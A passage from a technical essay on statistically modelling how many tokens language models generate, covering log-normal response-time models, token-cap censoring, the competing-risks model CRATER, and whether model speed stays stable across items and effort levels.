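The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Zheng and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that enough runs have stopping rates close to zero. They also assume that each run keeps the same rate throughout. But in their own example, a model that won't stop until it has closed the last bracket of a data file, the rate is near zero at first and rises sharply at the end. A model solving a mathematics problem probably behaves similarly, rarely stopping before it has an answer and usually stopping soon afterwards. The theorem also doesn't single out the log-t, whose tail eventually falls more slowly than any power of n.

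Chat prompts differ from benchmark items in that a request for a story has good answers of many lengths, while a mathematics problem has one answer to reach. Even within the chat data, token counts varied less for more constrained requests. The 90th percentile was 3.0 times the median for code and other structured output, compared with 7.5 times for conversation and roleplay.

For benchmark items, the evidence is mostly examples. Wang and colleagues ran selected prompts 100 times each and show six, from arithmetic, programming and long documents, in which the longest response was 2.0 to 4.0 times the median. They describe this as consistent with heavy tails, but log-normal counts with a standard deviation of 0.43 on the log scale would also typically produce a maximum of about 2.9 times the median in 100 runs. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)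 fits gamma curves to the token counts of two small models on single mathematics problems and finds that they match closely by eye. Gamma and log-normal curves look much alike when the spread is small, so this result is compatible with either.

Token counts for a third model in that paper, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had two separate peaks. Drawing on earlier work, the paper explains that the model sometimes recalls a memorised solution and sometimes works the problem out. A single bell curve on the log scale can't describe this mixture, and the average log count would fall between the peaks, at a length the model seldom produces.

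### What heavy tails do to estimates of speed

Without a cap, a log-t distribution has no finite mean. Very long responses are rare but still dominate the average, so the mean token count does not converge as runs accumulate. The log-normal response-time model avoids this problem because it averages logarithms. With ν = 3.5, the log counts have a finite mean and variance, and the estimate of τ still converges on the right value.

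If the noise is log-t with ν = 3.5, an analyst who averages log counts needs about 1.6 times as many runs for the same precision as one who uses the best method for that distribution. The median of the log counts is a simple alternative. Its variance is about 22% lower than the mean's under this log-t but about 57% higher under a log-normal, so the better choice depends on how heavy the tails are. Zheng and colleagues found that estimates of the centre of a prompt's distribution settle after a few runs, while estimates of its spread take longer. They used 20 runs per prompt as a compromise.

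Suppose a model normally uses 4,000 tokens on each of ten equally long items, but gets stuck on one and writes 40,000. Its average count rises by 90%. Its average log count rises by 0.23, so its estimated τ falls by 0.23 and it appears to use 26% more tokens on every item. The outlier has less effect on the log scale, but it still raises the predicted counts for the nine items where the model didn't get stuck. It also lowers the tenth item's α, so that item gets less weight in estimating every other model's speed.

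Some models produce runaway responses more often than others. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues flagged 956 combinations of prompt and model, fewer than 1% of the total, in which at least one of the ten responses degenerated, usually into endless repetition. The smallest Llama model accounted for more than 40% of them, and two of the 13 models had none. Runaway responses therefore bias comparisons between models, because they make the models prone to them look slower on every item, even though those models may work at an ordinary pace on almost every run.

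### What a token cap hides

Evaluators usually set a token cap, which removes the extreme counts but hides how long the stopped responses would have been. Suppose two models answer the same item many times. Without a cap, their token counts are log-normal with medians of 8,000 and 16,000, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale. If the evaluator stops every response at 10,240 tokens, the cap in the LaRT data, about 36% of the first model's runs and 74% of the second's reach it.

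| Treatment of capped runs | First model | Second model | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, geometric mean | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.00 |
| Record them as 10,240, geometric mean | 6,730 | 9,160 | 1.36 |
| Drop them, geometric mean | 5,300 | 6,700 | 1.26 |
| Record them as 10,240, median | 8,000 | 10,240 | 1.28 |

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log count, which the response-time model uses. Recording capped runs as 10,240 tokens shrinks the gap between the two models from a factor of 2 to 1.36. Dropping those runs makes the error worse, because the slower model loses more of its long runs. The median is correct for the faster model, since fewer than half its runs hit the cap, but for the slower model we know only that the true median is at least 10,240.

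More runs don't correct this error, because the same cap applies to all of them, and repetition can make it look like a real finding. On an item a quarter as long, with medians of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, few runs reach the cap, and the apparent ratio between the models is 1.95 rather than the 1.36 seen on the longer item. This difference would recur in every new set of runs, so it would pass the test for a model-by-item interaction even though both models' speeds are stable.

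Statisticians correct for censoring by changing what a capped run contributes to the fit. A finished run contributes the probability density at its token count. A capped run contributes only the probability of exceeding the cap, which under the log-normal model is

P(T > C) = Φ((β − τ − ln C) × α)

where C is the cap and, as before, Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The program then looks for the values of β and τ that best explain both the finished counts and the number of capped runs. In the example it would recover the twofold gap.

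The correction assumes that token counts stay log-normal beyond the cap, where there are no data to check this. The second model's estimated median of 16,000 lies in that region. If the true tail is log-t, or if some capped runs are loops that would never have ended, the estimate could be far off. Raising the cap until most runs finish is safer, though more expensive.

Caps may also explain some reports of unusual distributions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes token lengths as roughly log-normal for standard models but two-peaked for reasoning models, with peaks "at constraint boundaries". It interprets this pattern as a sign that reasoning models have learned response templates. But a cap alone would produce a peak at the boundary, because every response that would have run longer is cut off there.

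### Correct, incorrect or unfinished

A token cap hides whether a truncated run would have reached the right answer, as well as how long it would have been. For example, one competition problem asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One run of Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. A second made an arithmetic error while checking 97, rejected it, and gave the wrong answer 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. Scoring the third run as wrong would treat it as the same kind of failure as the second, although it might have found 97 under a higher cap.

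The example comes from *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026), which proposes a model called CRATER that treats correct, incorrect and unfinished runs as separate outcomes. CRATER is a competing-risks model, a type that medical statisticians use when patients can die of one of several causes or survive to the end of a study. In CRATER, finishing correctly and finishing incorrectly correspond to two causes of death, tokens take the place of time, and a capped run corresponds to a patient who is still alive when the study ends.

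The central quantity is the *hazard*, the rate at which runs that are still going come to a particular end. Suppose 400 runs are unfinished at 1,000 tokens, and over the next 100 tokens 40 of them finish correctly and 10 incorrectly. The hazards are then about 0.10 and 0.025 per 100 tokens. Writing h₁ for the hazard of a correct finish and h₂ for that of an incorrect one, the probability that a run is still unfinished at t tokens is

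S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ (h₁(u) + h₂(u)) du)

and the probability that it has finished correctly by then is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du

The same formula with h₂ gives F₂, the probability of an incorrect finish, and the three probabilities add up to 1. If h₁ were a constant 0.6 per 1,000 tokens and h₂ a constant 0.2, then after 1,000 tokens 41% of runs would be right, 14% wrong and 45% unfinished. After 4,000 tokens the figures would be 72%, 24% and 4%. A capped run enters the fit only through S, so the program uses the fact that the run lasted 4,096 tokens without assuming how it would have ended.

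CRATER builds each hazard from three parts:

ln h_k(s) = w_k · x + ln s + g_km(s)

Here s is the token count as a fraction of the cap, and k is 1 for correct and 2 for incorrect. The vector x contains ten numbers computed from the question's text, chosen to separate questions by difficulty and subject, and the weights w_k set how much each number raises or lowers the hazard. The function g_km is a curve for model m and outcome k, made of straight segments joined at 18 fixed points. A penalty discourages changes of slope unless the data support them.

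Jiang and colleagues applied this to 2,787 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They fitted it on half the problems and tested it on the other half. Ten configurations of open Qwen and Gemma models answered each problem ten times, and 3.4% of the 278,700 responses hit the token cap. The models ran with thinking mode off and averaged between about 530 and 1,230 tokens per response, so the results concern ordinary step-by-step answers, not the much longer working of reasoning models.

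The test questions show why separating the outcomes is worthwhile:

| Configuration | Correct | Incorrect | Hit the cap | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 578 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 82.0% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 1,096 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

Most of Qwen2.5-7B's failures are wrong answers, while most of Qwen3.5-9B's are runs that hit the token cap. When Qwen3.5-9B finishes, it is right 97.7% of the time, about the same as Gemma4-31B. This comparison somewhat favors Qwen3.5-9B, because the questions it leaves unfinished are probably hard. Still, a larger cap would help it far more than it would help Qwen2.5-7B.

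In every configuration, the hazard of a correct finish rises early and then declines. The hazard of an incorrect finish declines less in some models, and for the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B it eventually exceeds the hazard of a correct finish. If time and correctness were conditionally independent given the model and item, the ratio of the two hazards would be the same at every token count.

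The fitted curves don't settle the matter, however, because they pool many questions that ten numbers describe only roughly. Easy questions finish early and correctly, so the runs still going at 3,000 tokens come disproportionately from hard ones. The ratio would change with length even if long and short runs on each question were equally likely to be right. With ten runs per question, comparing the shorter and longer runs within each question would separate the two explanations.

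### How well the competing-risks model predicts

Jiang and colleagues measured fit by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual outcome over all budgets up to the cap, so lower scores are better. On new questions CRATER scored 0.0910, compared with 0.0939 when they forced the hazards to be constant over tokens, 0.0973 when they removed the question information, and 0.0996 when they did both. The improvements are consistent but modest. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not predict the outcome of a single run.

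The question information cut the error by 19% on the questions used for fitting, but by only 6% on new ones. Averages over all questions also hide errors at each level of difficulty. For the two Gemma models that the paper examines by level, correct answers arrived earlier than predicted on the easiest questions and later than predicted on the hardest.

Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap when they used CRATER to predict how often at least one of ten runs would be correct within 512 tokens. Treating the runs as independent, each with the predicted chance of success, gave 90%, but the observed figure was 51%. Runs of one model on one question tend to succeed or fail together, for reasons that the ten question features don't capture. If a model always answered half the questions correctly and always failed the rest, its average chance of success would be 50%, and ten attempts would still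 solve only half the questions. After the team added a term for this hidden variation between questions, the prediction fell to 52%. In the response-time equation, γ represents the same kind of lasting difference, but in length instead of success.

The practical application was routing, which means choosing a model and a token cap for each question before generation. The reference policy sent every question to Gemma4-31B with the full cap and got 97.3% right. A router based on CRATER got 96.4% right at 53% lower cost. A simpler router, which predicted from the 20 most similar questions in the fitting data, matched that accuracy at 44% lower cost than the reference. Even a policy that picked a model at random with fixed probabilities, regardless of the question, had the same accuracy and saved 20%.

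These savings depend on invented prices that rise with model size, with a token from Gemma4-31B costing about 11 times as much as one from the much smaller Qwen3.6 model. When Jiang and colleagues gave all models the same base price, the router's savings fell to between 6% and 12%, and its accuracy dropped below the limit they had set. Most of the actions the router chose also kept the full token cap. The result therefore better supports predicting which model can handle a question than predicting how many tokens it needs.

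### Doing without a speed parameter

CRATER has no counterpart to τ. It gives each model two curves, each with up to 18 changes of slope, so no single number summarises the model's pace. An evaluator can calculate the expected token use of two models on a given question up to a given cap, but the ratio changes with the question and the cap. A statement such as "this model uses half as many tokens as that one" therefore has no general meaning in CRATER.

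CRATER loses τ, but it doesn't assume a log-normal shape or extrapolate beyond the cap. It also allows right and wrong answers to have different lengths, which LaRT does not. This is a good trade for choosing a budget, but the loss of τ is more serious when comparing models that answered different items or checking whether a model keeps the same pace on all of them.

CRATER also has a restriction much like stable speed. The weights w_k are the same for all models, so a question that halves the hazard of a correct finish for one model halves it for every other. The formula therefore can't represent a question that is quick for Gemma and slow for Qwen, although such interactions appeared in the CASTILLO data. Jiang and colleagues have ten runs for every pair of model and question, enough to estimate these interactions directly, but they made CRATER flexible in the shape of its curves instead.

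## Comparisons across items: whether a model's pace stays the same as problems get harder

If speed is stable, the ratio between two models' token counts is the same for easy and hard items, and for arithmetic problems and logic puzzles. An evaluator can check this without repeated runs by averaging over many items of each kind, because chance variation between runs mostly cancels out. A rise or fall in the counts alone isn't evidence either way, since the formula allows an item any time intensity.

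### Rankings of models by token overhead

The best evidence for a general pace comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, which defines a model's *overhead* on an item as T/W, the response's token count divided by the amount of work in the item. For some purposes, W comes from the benchmark itself, such as the number of steps in the reference solution to an arithmetic problem. For comparisons between benchmarks, W is the token count of the most efficient reference model that solved the item.

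Fourteen open models answered four benchmarks: arithmetic word problems, logical proofs, constraint puzzles, and CogniLoad, in which a model tracks changing facts about several people. For each pair of benchmarks, the paper correlated the models' ranks on one with their ranks on the other, once by average overhead and once by accuracy. The median correlation was 0.73 for overhead and 0.34 for accuracy. The overhead ranking was more stable in five of the six pairs, all but arithmetic with constraint puzzles, where the correlation was 0.60 for overhead and 0.78 for accuracy.

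Some models are therefore wordy on most kinds of task. But the estimates are rough because there are only 14 models. For example, the interval for the correlation in overhead between proofs and constraint puzzles runs from 0.02 to 0.78. The results also depend on the choice of W. With the benchmarks' own measures of work, the median correlation for overhead is 0.58, and overhead has a higher correlation than accuracy in four pairs.

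Stable ranks are also a much weaker property than stable speed. If three models use 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens on one benchmark and 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on another, their ranks are the same on both, but the second model goes from using twice as many tokens as the first to using ten times as many.

A stricter check is possible within a benchmark, using another quantity from the same paper:

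κ = mean(T) / (mean(W) × mean(T/W))

If κ is 1, overhead is unrelated to the size of the item. If κ is below 1, the model uses fewer tokens per unit of work on larger items. All 25 models tested on CogniLoad had a κ below 1. This is compatible with stable speed, because W is only a proxy for time intensity. But the values range from 0.24 to 0.60, and they would all be the same if each model's token count were a fixed multiple of every other model's, because the multiple would cancel out of the formula.

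| CogniLoad | OpenAI's o3 | Qwen3-32B | Ratio, Qwen to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per item | 5,869 | 4,383 | 0.75 |
| Mean tokens per unit of work | 19.8 | 22.8 | 1.15 |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

If the models' speeds were stable across items, the first two ratios would be equal. But Qwen used fewer tokens than o3 by the first average and more by the second. The second average gives more weight to small items, so Qwen must have used more tokens than o3 on small items and fewer on large ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each model answered at least 1,398 items. The token limit doesn't explain the reversal either, because it cut off about 2% of o3's responses and almost none of Qwen's, which would have made the reversal look smaller.

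κ also rises with accuracy. The five models that answered at least 75% of CogniLoad correctly had values from 0.52 to 0.60, while the five that answered fewer than 30% correctly had values from 0.24 to 0.40. Abler models lengthened their work more as the items grew. In the hierarchical framework, response time shouldn't depend on ability once speed is known, so this is a more serious problem than a few odd items would be.

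### Human response times and reasoning length

Time intensity is meant to be a property of the item, so the same items should take long for very different respondents. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by comparing people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens that models generated on the same problems. They didn't use the models' processing time because it depends more on the hardware than on how much work the model does on a problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

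The published study covers seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic. Within each kind, problems that took people longer also tended to take DeepSeek-R1 more tokens, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. Kinds of task that were more demanding for people also tended to be more demanding for models. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and a set of visual puzzles called ARC was the most demanding. In ARC, the respondent works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

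If people and models shared the same time intensities and kept constant speeds, the correlations would be close to 1, apart from noise. One set of times accounts for about 79% of the variation in the other when the correlation is 0.89, but only about 12% when it is 0.34. The items therefore make somewhat similar demands on people's and models' time, but on some tasks the similarity is small.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish stable speed. Suppose people take 10, 20 and 40 seconds on three items, while a model uses 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The logarithms correlate perfectly, but from each item to the next, the human time doubles while the token count quadruples. The correlation supports the idea that items have a time intensity, but it doesn't show whether every respondent's times scale by the same factor.

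### The objections of Dujmović and Hu

The study drew several critical letters in 2026. Dujmović objected that a correlation in behaviour doesn't show that people and models reason by similar mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that the agreement is an empirical regularity worth explaining, and left open what produces it. Hu argued that reasoning tokens may be "performative scaffolding", text that a model has learned to produce, and needn't record the cost of solving the problem. (Vankov and colleagues objected on other grounds, from experiments with reasoning effort.)

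Dujmović is right about mechanisms, but the log-normal model doesn't depend on them. Two systems can take longer on the same items for different reasons.

Hu's objection is more relevant here. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning*, replies that the length of a trace can track difficulty even if the trace is not a faithful record of the computation. That is a good reply for the correlation between length and difficulty, but stable speed also requires any unnecessary text to grow in proportion to the rest. Suppose two models need the same number of tokens for each item, but one adds 2,000 unnecessary tokens to every response. It would write 3,000 tokens on an item that the other model finishes in 1,000, and 18,000 on an item that takes the other model 16,000. The ratio of their lengths would fall from 3 to about 1.1.

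Some evidence suggests that surplus text varies between items. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model had settled on its final answer but kept generating reasoning. How often this happened depended on task difficulty. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. If the saving is much larger on some items than on others, token counts combine the text generated before the model settles on an answer with surplus text that doesn't grow in proportion to it.

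### The same change of item, with different effects

Davidson's own experiment tests this more directly because it varies the items in a controlled way. Each item shows two invented social media posts, and the respondent chooses which one is more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy when the posts differ greatly in offensiveness. When both contain the same slur, or neither contains one, the respondent has to look at other details, such as the topic or the replies. The items are similar in length and have no correct answer. Davidson collected 27,810 decisions from 1,854 people and gave the same pairs to six reasoning models.

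The correlation between human times and reasoning tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results within each of the 28 combinations of slurs. Averaging within random groups left it below 0.2, so the high figures reflect what the decisions in each combination had in common, not just the averaging.

The same kinds of pair thus largely took longer for both people and models, but the size of the increase varied widely. People took 31% more time on pairs with the same slur in both posts than on other pairs, while the models' reasoning was between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer. Under stable speed, these percentages would all be the same. Instead, the ratio of Qwen's token count to Gemini's was about 2.7 times as high on same-slur pairs as on other pairs (4.06/1.51).

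Giving each item its own slope φ wouldn't fix this. The models' increases would then have to follow the order of their overall speeds, so either the fastest or the slowest model would have the smallest increase. Gemini had the smallest increase, but it averaged 898 reasoning tokens per pair, while three of the other models averaged fewer and two averaged more.

People took 26% longer on pairs of a homophobic post and a racist one than on the easiest pairs, which put a racist post beside a harmless one. Grok 4 used more than ten times as many tokens on the first kind of pair as on the second. Other models reasoned longest on other combinations. Most of these averages come from hundreds of pairs or more, so such differences are very probably model-by-item interactions and not noise.

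### Shorter work on harder problems

Davidson's hard items made everyone's work longer, though by different amounts. On some mathematics problems, however, work gets shorter as difficulty increases. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems, most of them unsolved when the team compiled it. They sorted the problems into four levels, from level 0, which contains ten problems with known solutions, to level 3, where solving a problem would be a major breakthrough. The table gives the average number of output tokens in failed runs.

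| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |

DeepSeek's failed runs were 31% shorter at level 3 than at level 0, and Gemini's were 36% shorter. The level 0 averages are uncertain because each model solved three of the ten problems, leaving seven failed runs. With successful runs included, the declines are 13% for DeepSeek and 26% for Gemini. The open models also had a limit of 128,000 tokens, which may have hidden some differences between levels.

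Wang, Motwani and colleagues suggest that models abandon each approach sooner on hard problems. Three open models changed strategy more often per thousand tokens as the difficulty level rose. In one response to a knot-volume problem with no stated level, DeepSeek wrote "I'm going to fail" and then guessed. But Kimi K2.6 changed strategy most often of the three and didn't write less on the hardest problems, so frequent switching doesn't always lead to an early stop.

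A decline in tokens doesn't by itself violate stable speed. Harder items also took people less time on van der Linden's management test. If every model's count fell by a third, an evaluator could give the hard problems a lower β. DeepSeek's and Gemini's counts changed by nearly the same proportion, with DeepSeek using 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemini at level 0 and 2.8 times as many at level 3. Kimi provides the evidence against a constant ratio, since it used 1.9 times as many tokens as Gemini at level 0 and 3.2 times as many at level 3.

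Logic puzzles show the opposite trend in length. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The table gives average token counts, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (84%) | 10,180 (70%) | 17,274 (58%) | 19,862 (6%) |
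| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77%) | 20,633 (53%) | 27,038 (45%) | 36,787 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77%) | 29,714 (56%) | 43,751 (41%) | 61,307 (1%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 (70%) | 19,033 (45%) | 23,104 (21%) | 23,609 (0%) |

Accuracy collapsed at the hardest level, but no model wrote less. This probably differs from the HorizonMath result because the problems are hard in a different way. A larger grid adds routine work, since there are more cells to fill and check, while an unsolved problem in number theory may be hard because nobody knows a promising next step. Berdoz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning did get shorter as puzzles approached the point where the models failed.

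The ratios are again mixed. DeepSeek V3.2 used 1.85 times as many tokens as GPT-5 on both the trivial puzzles and the hardest ones, although the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 2.0 at the difficulty levels in between. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B used almost the same number on trivial puzzles, but Kimi used 2.6 times as many on the hardest. A steeper slope for hard puzzles can't explain both results, because it would also have widened the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.

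Qwen's count hardly changed between the last two levels, while Kimi's rose by 40%. Qwen was also the least accurate model at each of the first three levels, so it may have reached the limit of its useful work sooner. This resembles the pattern in κ, where weaker models lengthened their responses less as items grew. If length rises with difficulty only while a model is making progress, the point where it stops rising depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The token ratio between two models of different ability would then vary across easy, middling and very hard items. Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit this explanation. It solved only one of the ten level 0 problems on HorizonMath, fewer than any other model, but was the only one whose work didn't shorten.

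### Right and wrong attempts at the same item

On HorizonMath, all seven models whose right and wrong runs were compared wrote more when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens on correct runs and 63,000 on incorrect ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, completed wrong answers averaged 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones. Neither comparison tests conditional independence, because the right and wrong answers come from different items, and the items with longer answers may be harder.

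Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates the two explanations by comparing attempts at the same item. Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, together with the original human records. The main analysis covers 400 visual puzzles of the ARC type, 4,091 human attempts and several open reasoning models. It fits the equation

ln t = item baseline + respondent baseline + s × correct + noise

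where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope s can differ between people and models. The item baseline corresponds to β, and the respondent baseline to −τ, except that all the people share one baseline because the records don't identify them. The equation is therefore close to the log-normal response-time model with one added term. Conditional independence requires s to be zero.

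For people, s was +0.24, so successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones on the same puzzle. For models, fitted separately, s was −0.23, so failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. In a joint fit, the two slopes differed by 0.66 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.81). The difference had the same sign when Wang compared each model separately with people.

People's right and wrong attempts had similar raw average times because two effects almost cancelled out. Easy puzzles were quick and people usually solved them, but on any given puzzle, the people who solved it had usually spent longer than those who didn't. The records of their actions suggest that this was because some people stopped early. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the slope fell by about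 half.

On the visual puzzles, failed model traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. This fits the idea that a model that hasn't found the rule keeps trying alternatives, so its text is longer and less likely to end in a right answer.

Conditional independence fails in such a case. Given the model's ability, its speed and the item's parameters, a long response is less likely to be right than a short one, whereas the hierarchical framework assigns both the same probability of being right.

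The violation could arise in two ways, which can't be distinguished with these data. A certain item may confuse a model on every run, so that it writes more than its speed predicts and usually fails. Or a model may do well on one run and take a wrong turn on the next. There was only one run per model and item, so the models' slope comes from differences between models that attempted the same item. Repeated runs would show how much of the slope also exists within a single model. The human slope has a similar weakness, because patient people may be both slower and more successful. Separate speeds and abilities for each person could account for part of that slope without any failure of conditional independence.

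The pattern also depends on the task. On a test of intuitive reasoning, failed model traces were about 39% longer than successful ones, while for people the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. On a relational reasoning task called Cortes, successful attempts were longer than failed ones, by about 52% for people and 36% for models, when Wang fitted the two groups separately.

A joint fit to the 58 shared Cortes items reversed the result for models, with failed traces about 65% longer. The reversal comes from the item baselines, which depend largely on human times because Cortes has 20,052 human attempts and only one attempt per model and item. If an item is unusually long for models but not for people, the joint fit can attribute the extra length to the models' errors. The separate fit is more relevant to a log that contains only models, but each model made just five to eight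 errors, too few to establish whether failed traces are longer or shorter. To account for the link between length and correctness, an evaluator would have to estimate it for each benchmark.

### How giving up distorts the estimates

An early stop on one hard item also affects the estimates for other items and other models. In the earlier table of three models and three items, each model used twice as many tokens as the one before it, and the formula fitted perfectly. Suppose model C stops early on item 3, at 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The table gives the new counts, with the refitted formula's predictions in brackets.

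| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean log | Speed τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 (583) | 2,000 (2,333) | 8,000 (5,879) | 7.60 | +0.54 |
| B | 1,000 (1,167) | 4,000 (4,666) | 16,000 (11,758) | 8.29 | −0.15 |
| C | 2,000 (1,470) | 8,000 (5,879) | 8,000 (14,814) | 8.53 | −0.39 |
| Mean log (= β) | 6.91 | 8.29 | 9.22 | 8.14 | |

The gap between B and C is now 8.53 − 8.29, which is 0.23 when calculated from the unrounded values, and exp(0.23) is 1.26. Because C gave up, it appears to use only 26% more tokens than B on every item, although it still uses twice as many on both of the items it worked through.

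The time intensity of item 3 falls from 9.68 to 9.22, so its typical count drops from 16,000 to about 10,100 tokens. This lowers the prediction for every model, including A (5,879 tokens) and B (11,758), even though neither of them changed its behaviour and both used about 36% more than predicted. If a fourth model worked through the item at B's pace, an evaluator using the new time intensity would judge it slower than it is.

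One remedy is to leave out C's failed attempt. The other eight counts fit the original formula exactly and restore the twofold gap between B and C. In real logs, this remedy introduces a different bias. Where failed attempts tend to be longer, as on Wang's visual puzzles, dropping them removes more long responses from the models that fail most, so those models look faster. The resulting τ describes a model's pace when it succeeds, which may be worth knowing but isn't its pace on the whole test.

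Keeping every attempt can hide the problem instead. A model may run long on items slightly beyond its ability and stop early on items far beyond it. If these deviations offset each other, the model's estimated speed would look reasonable but be wrong for both kinds of item. The average of the model's residuals can't reveal the error, because the fit forces it to zero. Plotting the residuals against θ − b, the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty, would show responses longer than predicted where the gap is slightly negative and shorter than predicted where it is strongly negative.

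## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

Logs from one setting can't show how a model's accuracy would change if it wrote less. To measure that speed-accuracy trade-off, an evaluator has to vary one model's pace on the same items. Goldhammer makes the same argument for controlling how long people spend on test items.

Correlations between reasoning length and errors can't replace these experiments, because hard items can produce both long reasoning and errors. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the median failed attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found that longer traces (the text of a model's reasoning) were associated with lower accuracy across ten reasoning models. These correlations alone don't show that less reasoning would mean fewer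 errors.

### What stable speed predicts

GPT-5.5 used 2.8 times as many tokens per item at extra-high effort as at medium effort on OckBench. If effort changes only the model's speed, τ falls by ln 2.8, about 1.03, and the same shift appears on every item j:

ln T_j(high) − ln T_j(low) = τ_low − τ_high

The time intensity β_j cancels because the item is the same at both settings, and so does any model-by-item interaction that doesn't change with effort. So a model that always writes too much on geometry can pass this test if effort multiplies its geometry counts by the same factor as its counts on other items. If the shifts differ across items by more than noise explains, one set of time intensities and one τ per setting can't describe both settings.

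The table shows three ways in which an effort control could work.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| High effort multiplies length by 2.5 | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| High effort raises a ceiling from 4,000 to 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| High effort adds 1,000 tokens | 1,200 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Under the log-normal model, a change in speed multiplies every item's token count by the same factor. This adds far more tokens to item 3 than to item 1, so a larger absolute increase on long items isn't evidence against stable speed unless the ratios also differ between items.

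### Three effort levels on GPT-OSS

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, May 2026) tested OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. The six tasks came from de Varda and colleagues' comparison with human response times: arithmetic in numbers, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning and intuitive judgements about causes. The models used greedy decoding (temperature zero), so each gave one response per item at each effort level.

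On both kinds of arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low effort, a ratio of about 1.0. The absolute differences were larger on formal logic and relational reasoning, where the traces were already longer. A common factor would also produce larger differences on longer traces, but it would lengthen the arithmetic traces by the same proportion. If effort lengthened the other tasks appreciably, no single change in τ can describe all six tasks. Hu and Wang describe the ratio as small for most combinations of model and task, so the violation in these data is probably modest.

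Token counts matched human times about equally well at every effort level. Across the six tasks, the correlation between their averages was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. The average correlation within tasks was also nearly the same at each level. Hu and Wang's Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, slightly favoured no difference between levels but were inconclusive.

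This stability is weak evidence about speed because, as in the original comparison with people, a correlation doesn't show whether every count changes by the same factor. Hu and Wang also said in advance that an unchanged match would be uninformative where effort didn't change length, which was the case on arithmetic.

They interpret effort as an upper limit on tokens, with training determining how the model divides its tokens among items. Such a limit would explain why short arithmetic traces didn't change. But the traces may also have stayed the same because a model has nothing useful to add once it has finished a simple sum, whatever the effort setting. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could look at easy items on which a model has room to write more.

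### A ceiling or a multiplier?

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* for eight newer models on mathematics, science, terminal tasks and software repairs. They selected the tasks that a model solved at every effort level. If the effort setting were only an upper limit, it should matter little on these tasks, yet higher effort usually cost more, in one case 42 times as much as the lowest level. They conclude that effort behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation" than an upper limit.

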